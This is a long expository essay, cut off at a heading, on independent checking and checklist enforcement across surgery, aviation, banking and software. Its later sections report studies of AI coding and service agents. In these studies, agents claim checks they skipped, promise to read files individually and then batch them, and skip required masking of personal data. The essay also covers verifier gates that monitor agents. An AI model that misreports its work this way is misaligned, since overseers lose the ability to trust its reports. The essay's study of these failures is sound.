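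Suppose an anaesthetist says he gave the antibiotic at 8:40, and a nurse nods. Both have now confirmed the dose, but they are relying only on his information. If she looks at the drip before he speaks, she has her own information. She may still answer to the same surgeon and want the operation to start on time, so she lacks the other two kinds of independence. She might still notice a missed dose, but she could be slower to mention it as a result.

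The National Academies chapter describes four common arrangements for software.

| Form | Who checks | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside team that reports to a part of the customer not involved in development | All three kinds |
| Modified | A separate company, with direction and money from the organisation that also runs development | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | The developer's own company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial |
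| Embedded | The developer's own company, under the same managers | None, strictly speaking |

The US Navy used the classical form of independent checking for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. A checker can also be only partly independent in less obvious ways, such as through its funding. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director instead of the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid part of the office's budget.

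### How two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose 1,000 pieces of work contain one fault each, and two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker misses 10% of the 100 faults that got past the first, so 10 faults (1%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 100 (10%) get past both, the same number as with one checker.

Checkers who never communicate can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 faults are hard, and each checker misses 40% of those but only 2.5% of the other 800. Each still misses 100 faults overall. But both checkers now miss 32 of the hard faults and perhaps one of the easy ones, or about 3% of the total. The second checker catches 90% of all faults but only about two-thirds of those the first one missed. The lower figure measures what an organisation gains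 by adding her, and it can't be worked out from her record alone.

A pair can also do better than 1% if they check different sources. If the anaesthetist reads the drug chart and the nurse looks at the drip, each can catch errors that don't appear in the other's source.

However, each checker may be less careful because the other is there. If that raised each one's miss rate from 10% to 35%, about 12% of faults would escape both, even if their misses were unrelated. One careful checker working alone would miss 10%.

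### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers have tried to make software safer by relying on separately written programs to fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a voting program takes the majority answer. A simpler form, which the Airbus A310 used to control its flaps and slats, compares two programs and raises an alarm when they disagree. The comparison can't detect a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

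Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

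Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been unrelated. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when unrelated failures would probably have produced none, and eight failed together in two cases. Versions from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

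Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand in hindsight. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for only one of the two angles that show it, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused either mistake.

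About half of the faults they found occurred in two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, programmers' own testing may remove most one-off mistakes and leave the subtle ones that many people make. If so, the faults left for a second checker are unusually hard to find.

The experiment used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Still, the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer among them had several faults in common with the others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concludes that extra versions may improve reliability by less than the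 usual calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for the most critical systems, where the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. Measuring how often two such programs fail together would take an impractical number of tests.

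### The second nurse

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. The written policy at a children's hospital in Sydney explicitly required this check to be independent. Neither nurse was to tell the other anything about the drug that might suggest the answer, and the policy included a flow chart of who should do what.

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses there as they gave 5,140 doses. The policy required a double-check for 3,563 doses, and a second nurse completed one for 3,332 (93.5%). Only 36 checks (1.0% of the 3,563 doses) were independent. In the other 3,296, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. An audit that recorded only whether two nurses had checked would have shown high compliance.

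These double-checks made no detectable difference to errors. The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed double-check and 71 per 100 without one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped.

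The double-check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to want help, and those with less than two years' experience asked for a double-check more often. But because nurses chose which doses to double-check, those doses may have differed from the rest in ways that adjustment did not remove. Only 7 of the 416 checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the lower error rate.

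In a simulation trial published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines that contained planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had caught errors at the single-check rate and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught about 89%, so the second nurse added about half the predicted gain.

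Shared blind spots may explain part of the shortfall, but some nurses also seem to have made less effort when working in pairs. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking had no overall benefit for them, but it raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5% for experienced nurses. Double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

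Evidence from elsewhere is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only three good-quality studies, one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors. Of the thirteen studies it covered, only three reported whether or how they had distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, likewise point out that researchers often measure adherence by whether a second check is documented. They attribute poor adherence partly to interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague, none of which more training in independence would remove.

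Two nurses can also check an incorrect step together and miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that happened early enough for the double-check to stop them. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had double-checked the incorrect step without recognising the mistake.

Even when the second nurse signs honestly, her colleagues may misunderstand what the signature covers. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust where, under trust policy, the second signature was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A manager could therefore believe two people had checked the pump when the second nurse had never claimed to check it.

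### The cost of distance

A checker from another department is less likely to defer to a colleague but also knows less about the work. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that independent checkers found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It had also found that the further the checkers were from the team's daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Embedded checkers can report a problem the same day, but they risk unconsciously approving a bad decision the group has already made.

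Outside approval of software changes has a similar problem. In many companies, a change advisory board or a senior manager must approve a change before a team can release it. The approver usually sees a summary, may have dozens of changes to consider, and often could not judge the code if she read it. Her authority is independent of the team, but she gets nearly all her information from the team that wants approval.

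*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reports that software teams needing external approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Its findings come from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. External approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The book recommends review by a colleague on the team, combined with automated tests.

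The finding about speed is unsurprising, since waiting for a board takes time. The finding about failures is harder to interpret. Respondents described their own organisations, and people who dislike an approval process may judge its results harshly. Companies also tend to add approvals after serious failures or where failures would be especially damaging. If an approval board reduced a troubled company's failure rate to the average, a survey would show no correlation between approval and failures. The results are a good reason to doubt that formal approval is enough, but they do not show that a knowledgeable outsider would find no problems.

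### Reliance on an assurance at TSB

An approver who cannot judge the work may ask the people who did it for a written assurance. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform and was going to run it. The data moved successfully, but the platform failed when customers started using it. Many could not reach their accounts, and some could see other customers' details.

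TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm's 2019 report concluded that the platform was not ready and that SABIS was not ready to operate it. It also criticised TSB's board for not challenging what it was told. The platform ran from two data centres, but the main load tests had covered only one, so they could not reveal differences in how the other was set up.

Before the move, SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready, relying partly on statements from its own suppliers. Much of what those suppliers had provided concerned their expectations and intentions rather than work they had finished and tested. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed and supervised its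 outsourcing to SABIS.

The board relied partly on its chief information officer, he relied partly on SABIS, and SABIS relied partly on its suppliers. If each accepted the statement from the level below without examining anything, these four levels of confirmation included at most one check, by the suppliers. SABIS's assurance also lacked any kind of independence, because SABIS was describing its own work and had an interest in saying yes.

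A bank's chief information officer cannot personally retest a platform, and any senior job involves relying heavily on other people. He can, however, ask which tests the supplier ran, on which equipment, with what results, and what remains unfinished. He can also have someone else repeat a few of the most important tests. Both investigations took place after the failure, when it was easier to see which questions mattered, but someone could have found out beforehand whether the second data centre had been tested.

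### A fresh context for AI-written code

AI has made it much easier to produce a second version of a program or a second set of tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many AI-written versions of one specification. A user can also ask a second agent to check the first one's work, but the second agent may run on the same model, read the first agent's explanation and accept the same misunderstanding.

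Sion and April tested two degrees of separation on three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. A builder agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 received each specification and a few tests, then wrote a program and more tests. A verifier then wrote further tests in a fresh context, without seeing the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. It worked first from the specification alone and then with the code as well.

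The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught. Each fault was a small change to a correct reference program, and the tests supplied at the start caught none of them. They ran every service five times.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code together | 93.7% |
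| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context, specification first and then code | 85.1% |

The builder had usually written correct code for the situations its tests missed. For example, a payment request carries a key so that a retry does not charge the customer twice. The builder correctly attached this key to the user, but never tested this. One planted fault attached the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried might pay twice. In ten opportunities to catch this fault or a similar one, the verifier's tests succeeded six times and the builder's never did.

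Using another provider's model did not improve detection. The GPT-5.5 verifier did worse than the Claude verifier on 13 of the 46 faults and better on none. However, this compares only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests or done less work. It used a little over half as many tokens as the Claude verifier (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes).

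The result also provides little evidence about the danger that Knight and Leveson identified. A different model might be most useful when the first one misunderstands the task, but the builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs. There was therefore no misreading of the specification for a second Claude agent to share or for GPT-5.5 to avoid.

Only between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests wrongly rejected the reference program. But when a release must pass every test, one mistaken test can block it, and if 0.7% of tests are wrong, about half of all sets of 100 will contain at least one mistaken test. When Sion and April applied such a rule to the verifier that had caught the most faults, it blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Someone would have had to examine the failed tests in those runs before release.

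The first count had been 14 of 15 because the researchers' test software was defective. It did not supply the inputs that some tests needed, so those tests failed even on correct programs. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed invalid. The defect was discovered after a builder agent rejected the complaints about its code and explained what was wrong with the tests. Sion and April disclosed this, kept the results of their preregistered analysis, and reported a corrected version separately. The correction slightly strengthened the case for a fresh context.

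The evidence for that is still narrow. The builder and the best verifier did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults, so the comparison depends on the other 12, and the verifier did better on 11 of those. There was no difference on the equipment service. The verifier also had extra time and, in its second phase, saw altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch. The builder got no second attempt with the same help. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more work rather than from independence. The researchers could check this by giving the builder an equal budget for another round of tests.

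The results from these three services, with ten requirements each, show that a capable agent can write correct code but leave gaps in its tests, and that another session of the same model can fill some of them. The gaps matter because a later change could break the code without failing any of the builder's tests. A developer can add this second check with little extra work by giving the second agent the specification and withholding the first agent's report until the second agent has written its tests. The sample is too small to establish how much a fresh context helps in a large product, where faults often arise between components that different people wrote.

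## Mandates, automatic gates and audits

A developer who tells a second agent to check the first one's work still needs a way to ensure that the check happens and finds what it should. Organisations enforce checks in three main ways, which differ in what they observe. A mandate requires people to do the check, and managers usually enforce it by looking at the record. A gate stops the work from proceeding until it detects that some condition of the work is met. An audit examines how people carried out the check or how many faults it catches.

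### Completion targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Recorded compliance is especially vulnerable to this. An anaesthetist who reads the drug chart before answering may hold up the operation, but the hospital gets the same credit towards a completion target if the anaesthetist only ticks the box, which takes a second.

Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year, and 200 patients reach the time-out without the antibiotic they need. Teams check the antibiotic carefully in 6,000 operations, record only those checks, and catch 90% of the missing doses in those operations. The hospital then sets a target of recording checks in 99% of operations. Its teams respond with hurried checks, which catch only 5% of missing doses.

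| What happens | Recorded compliance | Missing doses caught |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 60% | 108 of 200 |
| All the extra checks are hurried | 99% | 112 of 200 |
| The extra checks are hurried, and a tenth of the careful ones become hurried too | 99% | 102 of 200 |
| Half of the extra checks are careful | 99% | 145 of 200 |

The hospital's managers would see the same 99% in the last three cases. They would also have lost information, because the blanks on the old forms showed where nobody had checked.

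The main argument for mandates, in the last row, is that many teams might never start the check without a rule. In Pickering's study, teams at one British hospital attempted a time-out in only 42% of operations. A rule also helps a nurse who would otherwise have to persuade a reluctant surgeon that the pause is worthwhile. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance under a mandate, and outcomes did not clearly improve, but nobody knows how many of their teams would have used the checklist voluntarily.

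The value of a mandate therefore depends on how many of the extra checks are real, which the completion rate doesn't measure. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, advises anyone proposing a new safeguard to identify a well-defined problem that it would prevent or reduce, rather than just calling it "good for safety." This advice is useful to managers considering a mandate because once they can name the fault, they can try to find out how often the check catches it.

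### Checklists that sense the switches

The electronic checklist on the Boeing 777 senses the position of many switches and controls, so it doesn't rely only on the crew's answers (Boorman, 2001, *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*). The flaps item turns green only when the flaps are in the planned take-off position. If a pilot said "fifteen, fifteen, green light" while the flaps were retracted, the item would still show as incomplete. "Checklist complete" doesn't appear until every item is done.

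The display also marks the crew's place in the checklist. In 1996, the captain of a DC-9 approaching Houston skipped the item that set the hydraulic pumps to high. The landing gear and flaps then did not extend normally, and he landed with the wheels up. An electronic checklist would have kept its marker on the hydraulics item. It also presents the normal checklists in order, so a crew that has skipped the taxi checklist sees it when they request the next checklist.

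However, the 777's electronic checklist controls only when a crew can sign off a checklist, and does not stop them from taking off or landing without doing any of the checklists. They can open the throttles while the flaps item is still white (incomplete).

Boorman, who worked for Boeing, and a colleague studied 81 airliner accidents to estimate how many electronic checklists would have prevented. For each accident, they multiplied the estimated probability that the crew had made a checklist error by the estimated probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident, and they added up the results. They estimated that a simple electronic checklist with no sensing and no link to the aircraft's alerts would have prevented about 8.3 accidents, the 777's version 15.2, and a version that also warned crews about unfinished checklists 19.5.

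These totals are informed guesses by two people who, as Boorman acknowledges, had some bias. The calculation also counts the accidents that the device would have prevented without subtracting any that the device might cause, for example if pilots stop looking at the controls because the screen is green.

### Whether crews relied on the display

Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani of NASA built two electronic checklists to compare with paper in a flight simulator. They reported their first results in 1991, and Segal described the experiment in more detail in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (1994). The computer could sense about 70% of the checklist items. With the "manual" version, the pilot touched each item on the screen, and the computer then verified it. The "automatic" version checked everything it could as soon as the pilot called up the list, and left the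 pilot only the items that were incomplete or that the computer couldn't sense.

Twelve crews from one airline took part, four with a paper checklist and four with each of two electronic types. On their last flight, the simulator imitated a bird strike just after take-off. A fire warning lit up for nine seconds and both engines lost power, the right one much more than the left. Five of the eight crews with electronic checklists shut down the left engine, which was the better one. One of the four crews with paper checklists made the same mistake.

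Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded from this experiment, in *Electronic Checklists* (1992), that crews may gather less information if a checklist encourages them to rely on it for a system's state instead of on the system's own indications. They had the same concern about pilots who perform a procedure from memory. In both cases, the pilot can complete the step without examining the engine.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it. If six of the twelve crews were going to shut down the wrong engine whichever type of checklist they used, chance alone would put at least five of those six in the electronic groups about 27% of the time. Segal notes that the findings had no rigorous statistical analysis. Crews that left both engines running discussed the aircraft's condition more, but they may have done so because they were unsure what to do.

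An experienced pilot who observed every flight from the cockpit also rated the automatic group highest. On communication and decision-making, it averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for paper and 3.83 for the manual version. The observer could see which checklist each crew was using, which may have influenced the ratings. The ratings may still be accurate despite the engine shutdowns, since a crew can work together smoothly and still act on a wrong belief about an engine. The automatic group also finished the after-start checklist fastest, which could mean that its crews were more efficient or that they looked at less.

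Relying on the display is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a pilot misses a wrong flap setting once in 20 times and the sensor misses it once in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it once in 200,000 times. If the pilot stops looking, the rate rises to once in 10,000, which is still far better than the pilot alone. The danger is greater for items the computer can't sense, because a pilot used to green lines may pay less attention to those too, and no sensor will catch what the pilot misses.

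### What a gate cannot sense

A gate can't directly detect what people know. The 777's computer can detect the position of the flaps, but not whether two pilots have understood their briefing. The pilots have to mark that item complete themselves, so the computer enforces it no better than a mandate would, although it displays it better. Similarly, an operating room could have a cabinet that stays locked until someone scans the antibiotic, but a scanner couldn't detect whether the anaesthetist had listened to the surgeon's warning about blood loss.

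A gate also doesn't check whether its condition is the right one. If a crew plans the wrong flap setting and then selects it, a sensor that compares the flaps with the plan will show a match. Many software teams use a gate that blocks a change from merging until all tests pass. That gate would accept the `test_runs` example, which calculates prices without checking them.

Some rules combine a condition that a machine can verify with one that requires judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline, but someone has to decide whether a conflict is material. If the firm leaves both checks to the program, the program may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

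False alarms are another drawback. Wiener describes frequent false alerts in early versions of the system that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground, although it later proved highly effective. People learn to ignore a warning that is often wrong. False alarms from a gate stop legitimate work, so its designers usually add an override. Staff who need the override every day may come to use it automatically, even when the gate is right.

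### Observing the conduct

An audit can include the parts of a check that a sensor misses. Overdyk and colleagues (2016) studied operating rooms where observers watched surgical teams by remote video and staff received real-time feedback. Feedback multiplied the odds of compliance with the time-out by 3.37. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half the teams had complied without feedback, 77% would have complied when staff received it.

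The feedback probably improved fidelity somewhat, because stopping work and gathering the team are part of the time-out and observers can see them on a screen. But staff also learned what the observers were looking for, so teams with higher scores may not catch more missing doses. The researchers could test this by measuring something the feedback didn't cover, such as whether teams noticed a missing instrument in a simulated operation. They could also check whether the improvement lasted after the feedback ended.

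Airlines have tried to reduce pilots' incentive to act differently when observed. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights with the crew's consent. They note errors and how the crew deals with them. They leave out the pilots' names, and the airline agrees not to use the notes for discipline. The pilots still know they are being watched, but they have less to lose by working as they usually do.

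Flight-data monitoring covers far more flights. Software searches the aircraft's recordings for events such as an approach that was too fast or a control check that the crew didn't complete. Airlines generally restrict who can identify the crew, and a pilots' union representative often makes any contact with them. A recorder can't show whether a pilot looked at the flap indicator before answering, so airlines need both methods. Protection from punishment makes sense for a pilot who made a mistake, but an airline may still have to act against a crew that deliberately skips the same check on nearly every flight, as the Bedford crew did.

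Recordings rarely show why something happened. Pilots can explain it through NASA's confidential reporting system, which Segal searched for accounts of how crews coordinate their work. In one report, a pilot was carefully verifying that the captain had his hand on the right controls during an engine shutdown when the aircraft passed the intended airport, and the crew landed at the wrong one. A recording would show the wrong landing but not that a careful check had helped to cause it. Segal warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a problem is only a minimum for how often it occurs.

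### Planted faults and mutation testing

Auditors who watch people perform a check still have to infer whether it would find a fault. They can measure this directly by inserting faults and counting how many the check finds. In software, mutation testing does this automatically.

Suppose a hospital program has a function, `in_time`, that checks whether a patient received an antibiotic within the last 60 minutes. The first line below is the original rule, the second is a version with a planted fault, and the third is the test.

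```
return minutes <= 60                      # original
return minutes < 60                       # planted fault
assert in_time(30) and not in_time(90)    # test
```

The planted fault wrongly rejects a dose given exactly 60 minutes ago. The test tries only 30 and 90 minutes, so it passes on both versions. If the developer adds `assert in_time(60)`, the test will pass on the original and fail on the altered version. A mutation testing tool makes many such changes, one at a time, and reports the share that the tests catch.

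Planting faults measures the tests' catch rate directly because the number of faults is known. If a tool plants 200 faults and the tests catch 150, their catch rate for those faults is 75%.

The result may not apply to other faults. Tools mostly make small changes to existing lines, so they can't easily imitate a requirement that the programmer forgot. Some changes also aren't faults. If the program records only whole minutes, `minutes < 61` behaves like the original, so no test could or should catch it. The tests must also pass on the correct program, since a test that always fails would "catch" every planted fault.

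The method is harder to use on surgical teams, because hospitals can't withhold an antibiotic from a patient to see whether anyone notices. Hospitals have to use simulated operations instead, where staff may be more alert because they expect something to go wrong. Goodhart's law also applies. If the trainers always leave out the antibiotic, teams will learn to look for that and may still miss an allergy.

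### Enforcement for AI agents

Developers have begun to use all three methods with AI agents, with very different amounts of evidence.

*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding agent of the same name whose written standing instructions require it to complete a checklist before it reports success. The agent must reread every file it changed, run the tools that check the code for errors, compare the result with each of the user's requirements, and delete its temporary files. If a check fails, it must keep working.

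An earlier version of the checklist instructed the agent only to run the required checks and fix any failures. Sen examined real tasks and found that the agent had skipped the error-checking tools in 7 of the 10 that changed code. The new wording specifies the exact command and the types of file that require it, but Sen gives no figure for how often the agent now complies. The agent did slightly better than two competitors on a general benchmark, but that result covers the whole system, so it can't show whether the checklist helped.

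Sen's experience with another instruction, which told the agent to begin each task by reading a particular file, is a reason for caution. Stronger wording improved compliance in tests, but in 92% of 91 real tasks the agent still did not read the file as instructed. In some of those tasks, it read the file with a different command. After further changes, compliance reached 100%, but again only in tests.

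For research tasks, the same instructions require the agent to visit ten websites and update a counter in a file after each one. The instructions call this file "your proof of work", but the agent writes it itself, so it could raise the counter without learning anything from the sites.

PolicyGuard (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) is closer to a gate. Its developers tested it on customer-service agents rather than coding agents. When an agent tries to make a change, such as cancelling a booking, a second AI model checks the conversation against the company's policy. If the agent has skipped a condition, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation, that model blocks the action and returns feedback on what is missing.

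The main test used 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. Each agent attempted every task four times and got credit for a task only if it succeeded all four times.

| Agent's model | Success without PolicyGuard | Success with PolicyGuard | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 12 |

The three agents together succeeded on 15 more tasks with PolicyGuard, and in 13 of those the agent should have refused a request. PolicyGuard did little to help agents carry out legitimate requests. The gains were also much smaller outside the airline tasks. With GPT 5.4, the agent succeeded on one more of the 114 retail tasks and one more of the 114 telecom tasks. Some of the gains for individual models could be due to chance, although the combined airline results support a real effect.

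Kang and colleagues also asked the GPT 5.4 agent to review its own pending actions, using the same policy and checklist. Its success rate rose by 4 points, compared with 12 when a separate verifier did the review. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so the difference can't be due to a more capable checker.

The verifier's performance depended heavily on what it could observe. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a simpler version, it could not check whether the customer had agreed to a change, so no change got through in any of the 104 runs that required one. An alternative gate, which used fixed code to check only the details of the requested action, reduced success for two of the three models because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Even the full PolicyGuard does not separately check what agents say, so an agent could promise a refund that the policy forbids,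 and the verifier would intervene only when the agent tried to issue it.

A company with thousands of rules might ask an AI model to decide which ones a fixed program can check. Rhodes found that models often get this wrong. In a set of rules written for an AI agent, GPT-4o classified 71% of the rules that required judgement as checkable by a program, and the other three models tested misclassified 29% to 62% of them. There were only 24 such rules, an AI model had supplied the reference answers, and the models tested were fairly old. But a newer model that Rhodes added later did worse, at 92%.

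The audit example is much smaller. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) re-checked ten announcements that an agent called azone_god had fixed a fault in a platform's code. They used fixed rules to look for the relevant code, such as a guard against a certain kind of attack. They found it in the named file in 6 cases. Counting matches anywhere in the code they searched raises the total to 8.

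The other four claims may still have been true, because Lei and Lei found relevant code for all ten. They did not run the code to see whether it worked. In two of the four cases, the code was in a different file from the one named, and in a third it was in a folder outside the search. They could not reproduce the fourth failure, and found the code in the named file. Another of their tests required the file to have changed no earlier than the announcement, so it would fail an agent that fixed the fault first and announced it afterwards.

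The audit also wasn't independent, since Lei and Lei run the platform and did the checking themselves. It isn't clear that an AI wrote the announcements, because Lei and Lei describe two of their other agents as based on language models but azone_god as "operated by the human author". The study usefully shows how to compare a claimed fix with the code, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often AI agents report fixes they haven't made.

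## The argument from human organisations to agents

A developer who gives an agent a checklist, a second reviewer or a gate is borrowing a method that people devised for one another. The argument that borrowed methods will work has three premises:

1. Agents show the same outward failure as people. They sign off checks that they skipped or that could not have revealed the fault.
2. The failure has causes similar enough for the same remedies to act on.
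3. The remedies worked for people.

Good evidence supports the first premise, since several studies have found agents claiming to have done checks when their transcripts contradict those claims. The third premise is less certain because the human studies rarely isolated the effect of a single remedy.

The second premise requires more similarity for some remedies than for others. Sleep helps a pilot who misses items because he is tired, but not one who never learned what the items were for. A sensor on the flaps detects a wrong setting regardless of why the crew missed it. Remedies that act on the work or the equipment can therefore carry over to agents even if agents miss items for completely different reasons, but remedies that act on the worker can carry over only if the agent has something comparable for them to change.

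### Causes in people and in agents

In the table, "tested" means that someone changed the proposed cause and the agents' behaviour changed. "Suggested" means that some findings fit the proposed cause, and "speculative" means that the cause is only a plausible idea.

| Cause in people | Closest proposed cause in agents | Status of the agent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Imitation of confident reports in the text the model learned from | Speculative |
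| Fatigue | Limits on context, the text a model can take into account at once | Suggested |
| Time pressure | Limits on effort, when a shortcut is available | Tested for the shortcut, suggested for the limits |
| Rank and fear of blame | Training that rewards apparent success | Suggested |

The human and agent cases match only loosely. A pilot may stop looking at the flaps after years of finding them correctly set. A coding agent's model doesn't normally change between sessions, so it can't grow complacent about one team's code in the same way. If it has something like a habit, it came from training, perhaps from the many human reports that end with "all tests pass". Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on reports that differ only in how candidly they describe unfinished checks.

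Long sessions might affect an agent somewhat as long shifts affect a nurse, because earlier instructions can lose influence as the context fills up. But the files in Smyth's review tasks were short enough for each model to take in at once, and agents still left many unread, so lack of context space can't be the whole explanation.

An agent also has no career to protect and no surgeon to face the next day. The closest equivalent to these pressures is training that rewards claiming success more than admitting failure.

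### Promised and actual procedure

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) relies heavily on this explanation and explicitly compares agents with surgical teams and airline crews. In the main task, an agent had to read 50 files individually, but it also had a tool that could process them in one batch. Shin measured the gap as the share of sessions in which the agent promised to follow the procedure minus the share in which it did so, according to the log. Claude Sonnet 4 promised in all ten of its basic sessions and complied in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

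Shin tested six models with four versions of the request.

| Version of the request | Average share of files read individually | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ("check these files") | 0% | 0% |
| "As a senior auditor" | 61% | 10% to 100% |
| "Do NOT batch read" | 66% | 0% to 100% |
| "Deadline tomorrow" | 75% | 30% to 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 0% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't print the full prompts, so readers can't tell how plainly the basic version told the models to open the files one at a time. When Shin explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. In another experiment, a single correction partway through the session made the agent comply in all 30 basic sessions. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a default that a clear instruction can change. All six models date from 2024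 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The deadline result is the opposite of what one would expect from people. A real deadline leaves an anaesthetist less time to look at the chart, but the words "deadline tomorrow" don't reduce the number of steps an agent can take. A model may instead treat them as a sign that the task matters.

Compliance also depended on the procedure. On average, the models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to. They complied 63% of the time when told to report on each file before opening the next. But when Shin told them to find and mask personal details before analysing some data, they did so in only 4% of sessions.

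Shin attributes this pattern to how developers train models. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. Suppose two agents both claim to have read 50 files individually and write equally good summaries, but one made 50 calls and the other made one. Someone who sees only the text will rate them equally. Training then does not favour the agent that did what it claimed, and both learn to sound cooperative. Shin presents this as a theorem and concludes that a gap between what agents say and what they do is inevitable when the reward depends only on text.

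The theorem's premises support a weaker conclusion than Shin's. Equal rewards alone don't make training favour either the promised procedure or the shortcut. To show that agents will take the shortcut, Shin also has to assume that training favours it because it takes less effort. Many developers also reward coding agents when their code passes tests, so the reward doesn't depend only on text. A version of Shin's point still holds, because a reward for working code is the same whether or not the report describes the checks accurately.

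Shin did not vary the reward. In the only training experiment, a pilot of 24 sessions, two small models learned from examples of good behaviour. They chose the right tool more often but never completed the procedure. OpenAI came closer to a direct test when it trained GPT-5 to admit failure on impossible tasks. GPT-5 then made fewer false claims than the older o3, although the two models also differed in other ways. The result suggests that training can change what an agent reports, but it does not establish what caused the false claims, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

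The evidence about shortcuts is better. When Shin removed the batch tool from three models, the average share of files read individually rose from 0% to 75%. Two models reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. The masking task had no batch tool, and agents still skipped the masking, so an available shortcut is only one of the causes.

Shin's historical comparison is weaker than the experiments. Shin argues that aviation and surgery had the same problem and solved it by observing behaviour, aviation with flight recorders and surgery with the WHO checklist. A flight recorder does provide a separate record of what the crew did, but a surgical checklist mostly records what someone ticked. Shin also credits the fall in complications in the eight-hospital study to making each confirmation observable, which that study could not establish. Shin relies on Brown's hospital, an extreme case, for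 the size of the gap in surgery.

### Agents that keep working

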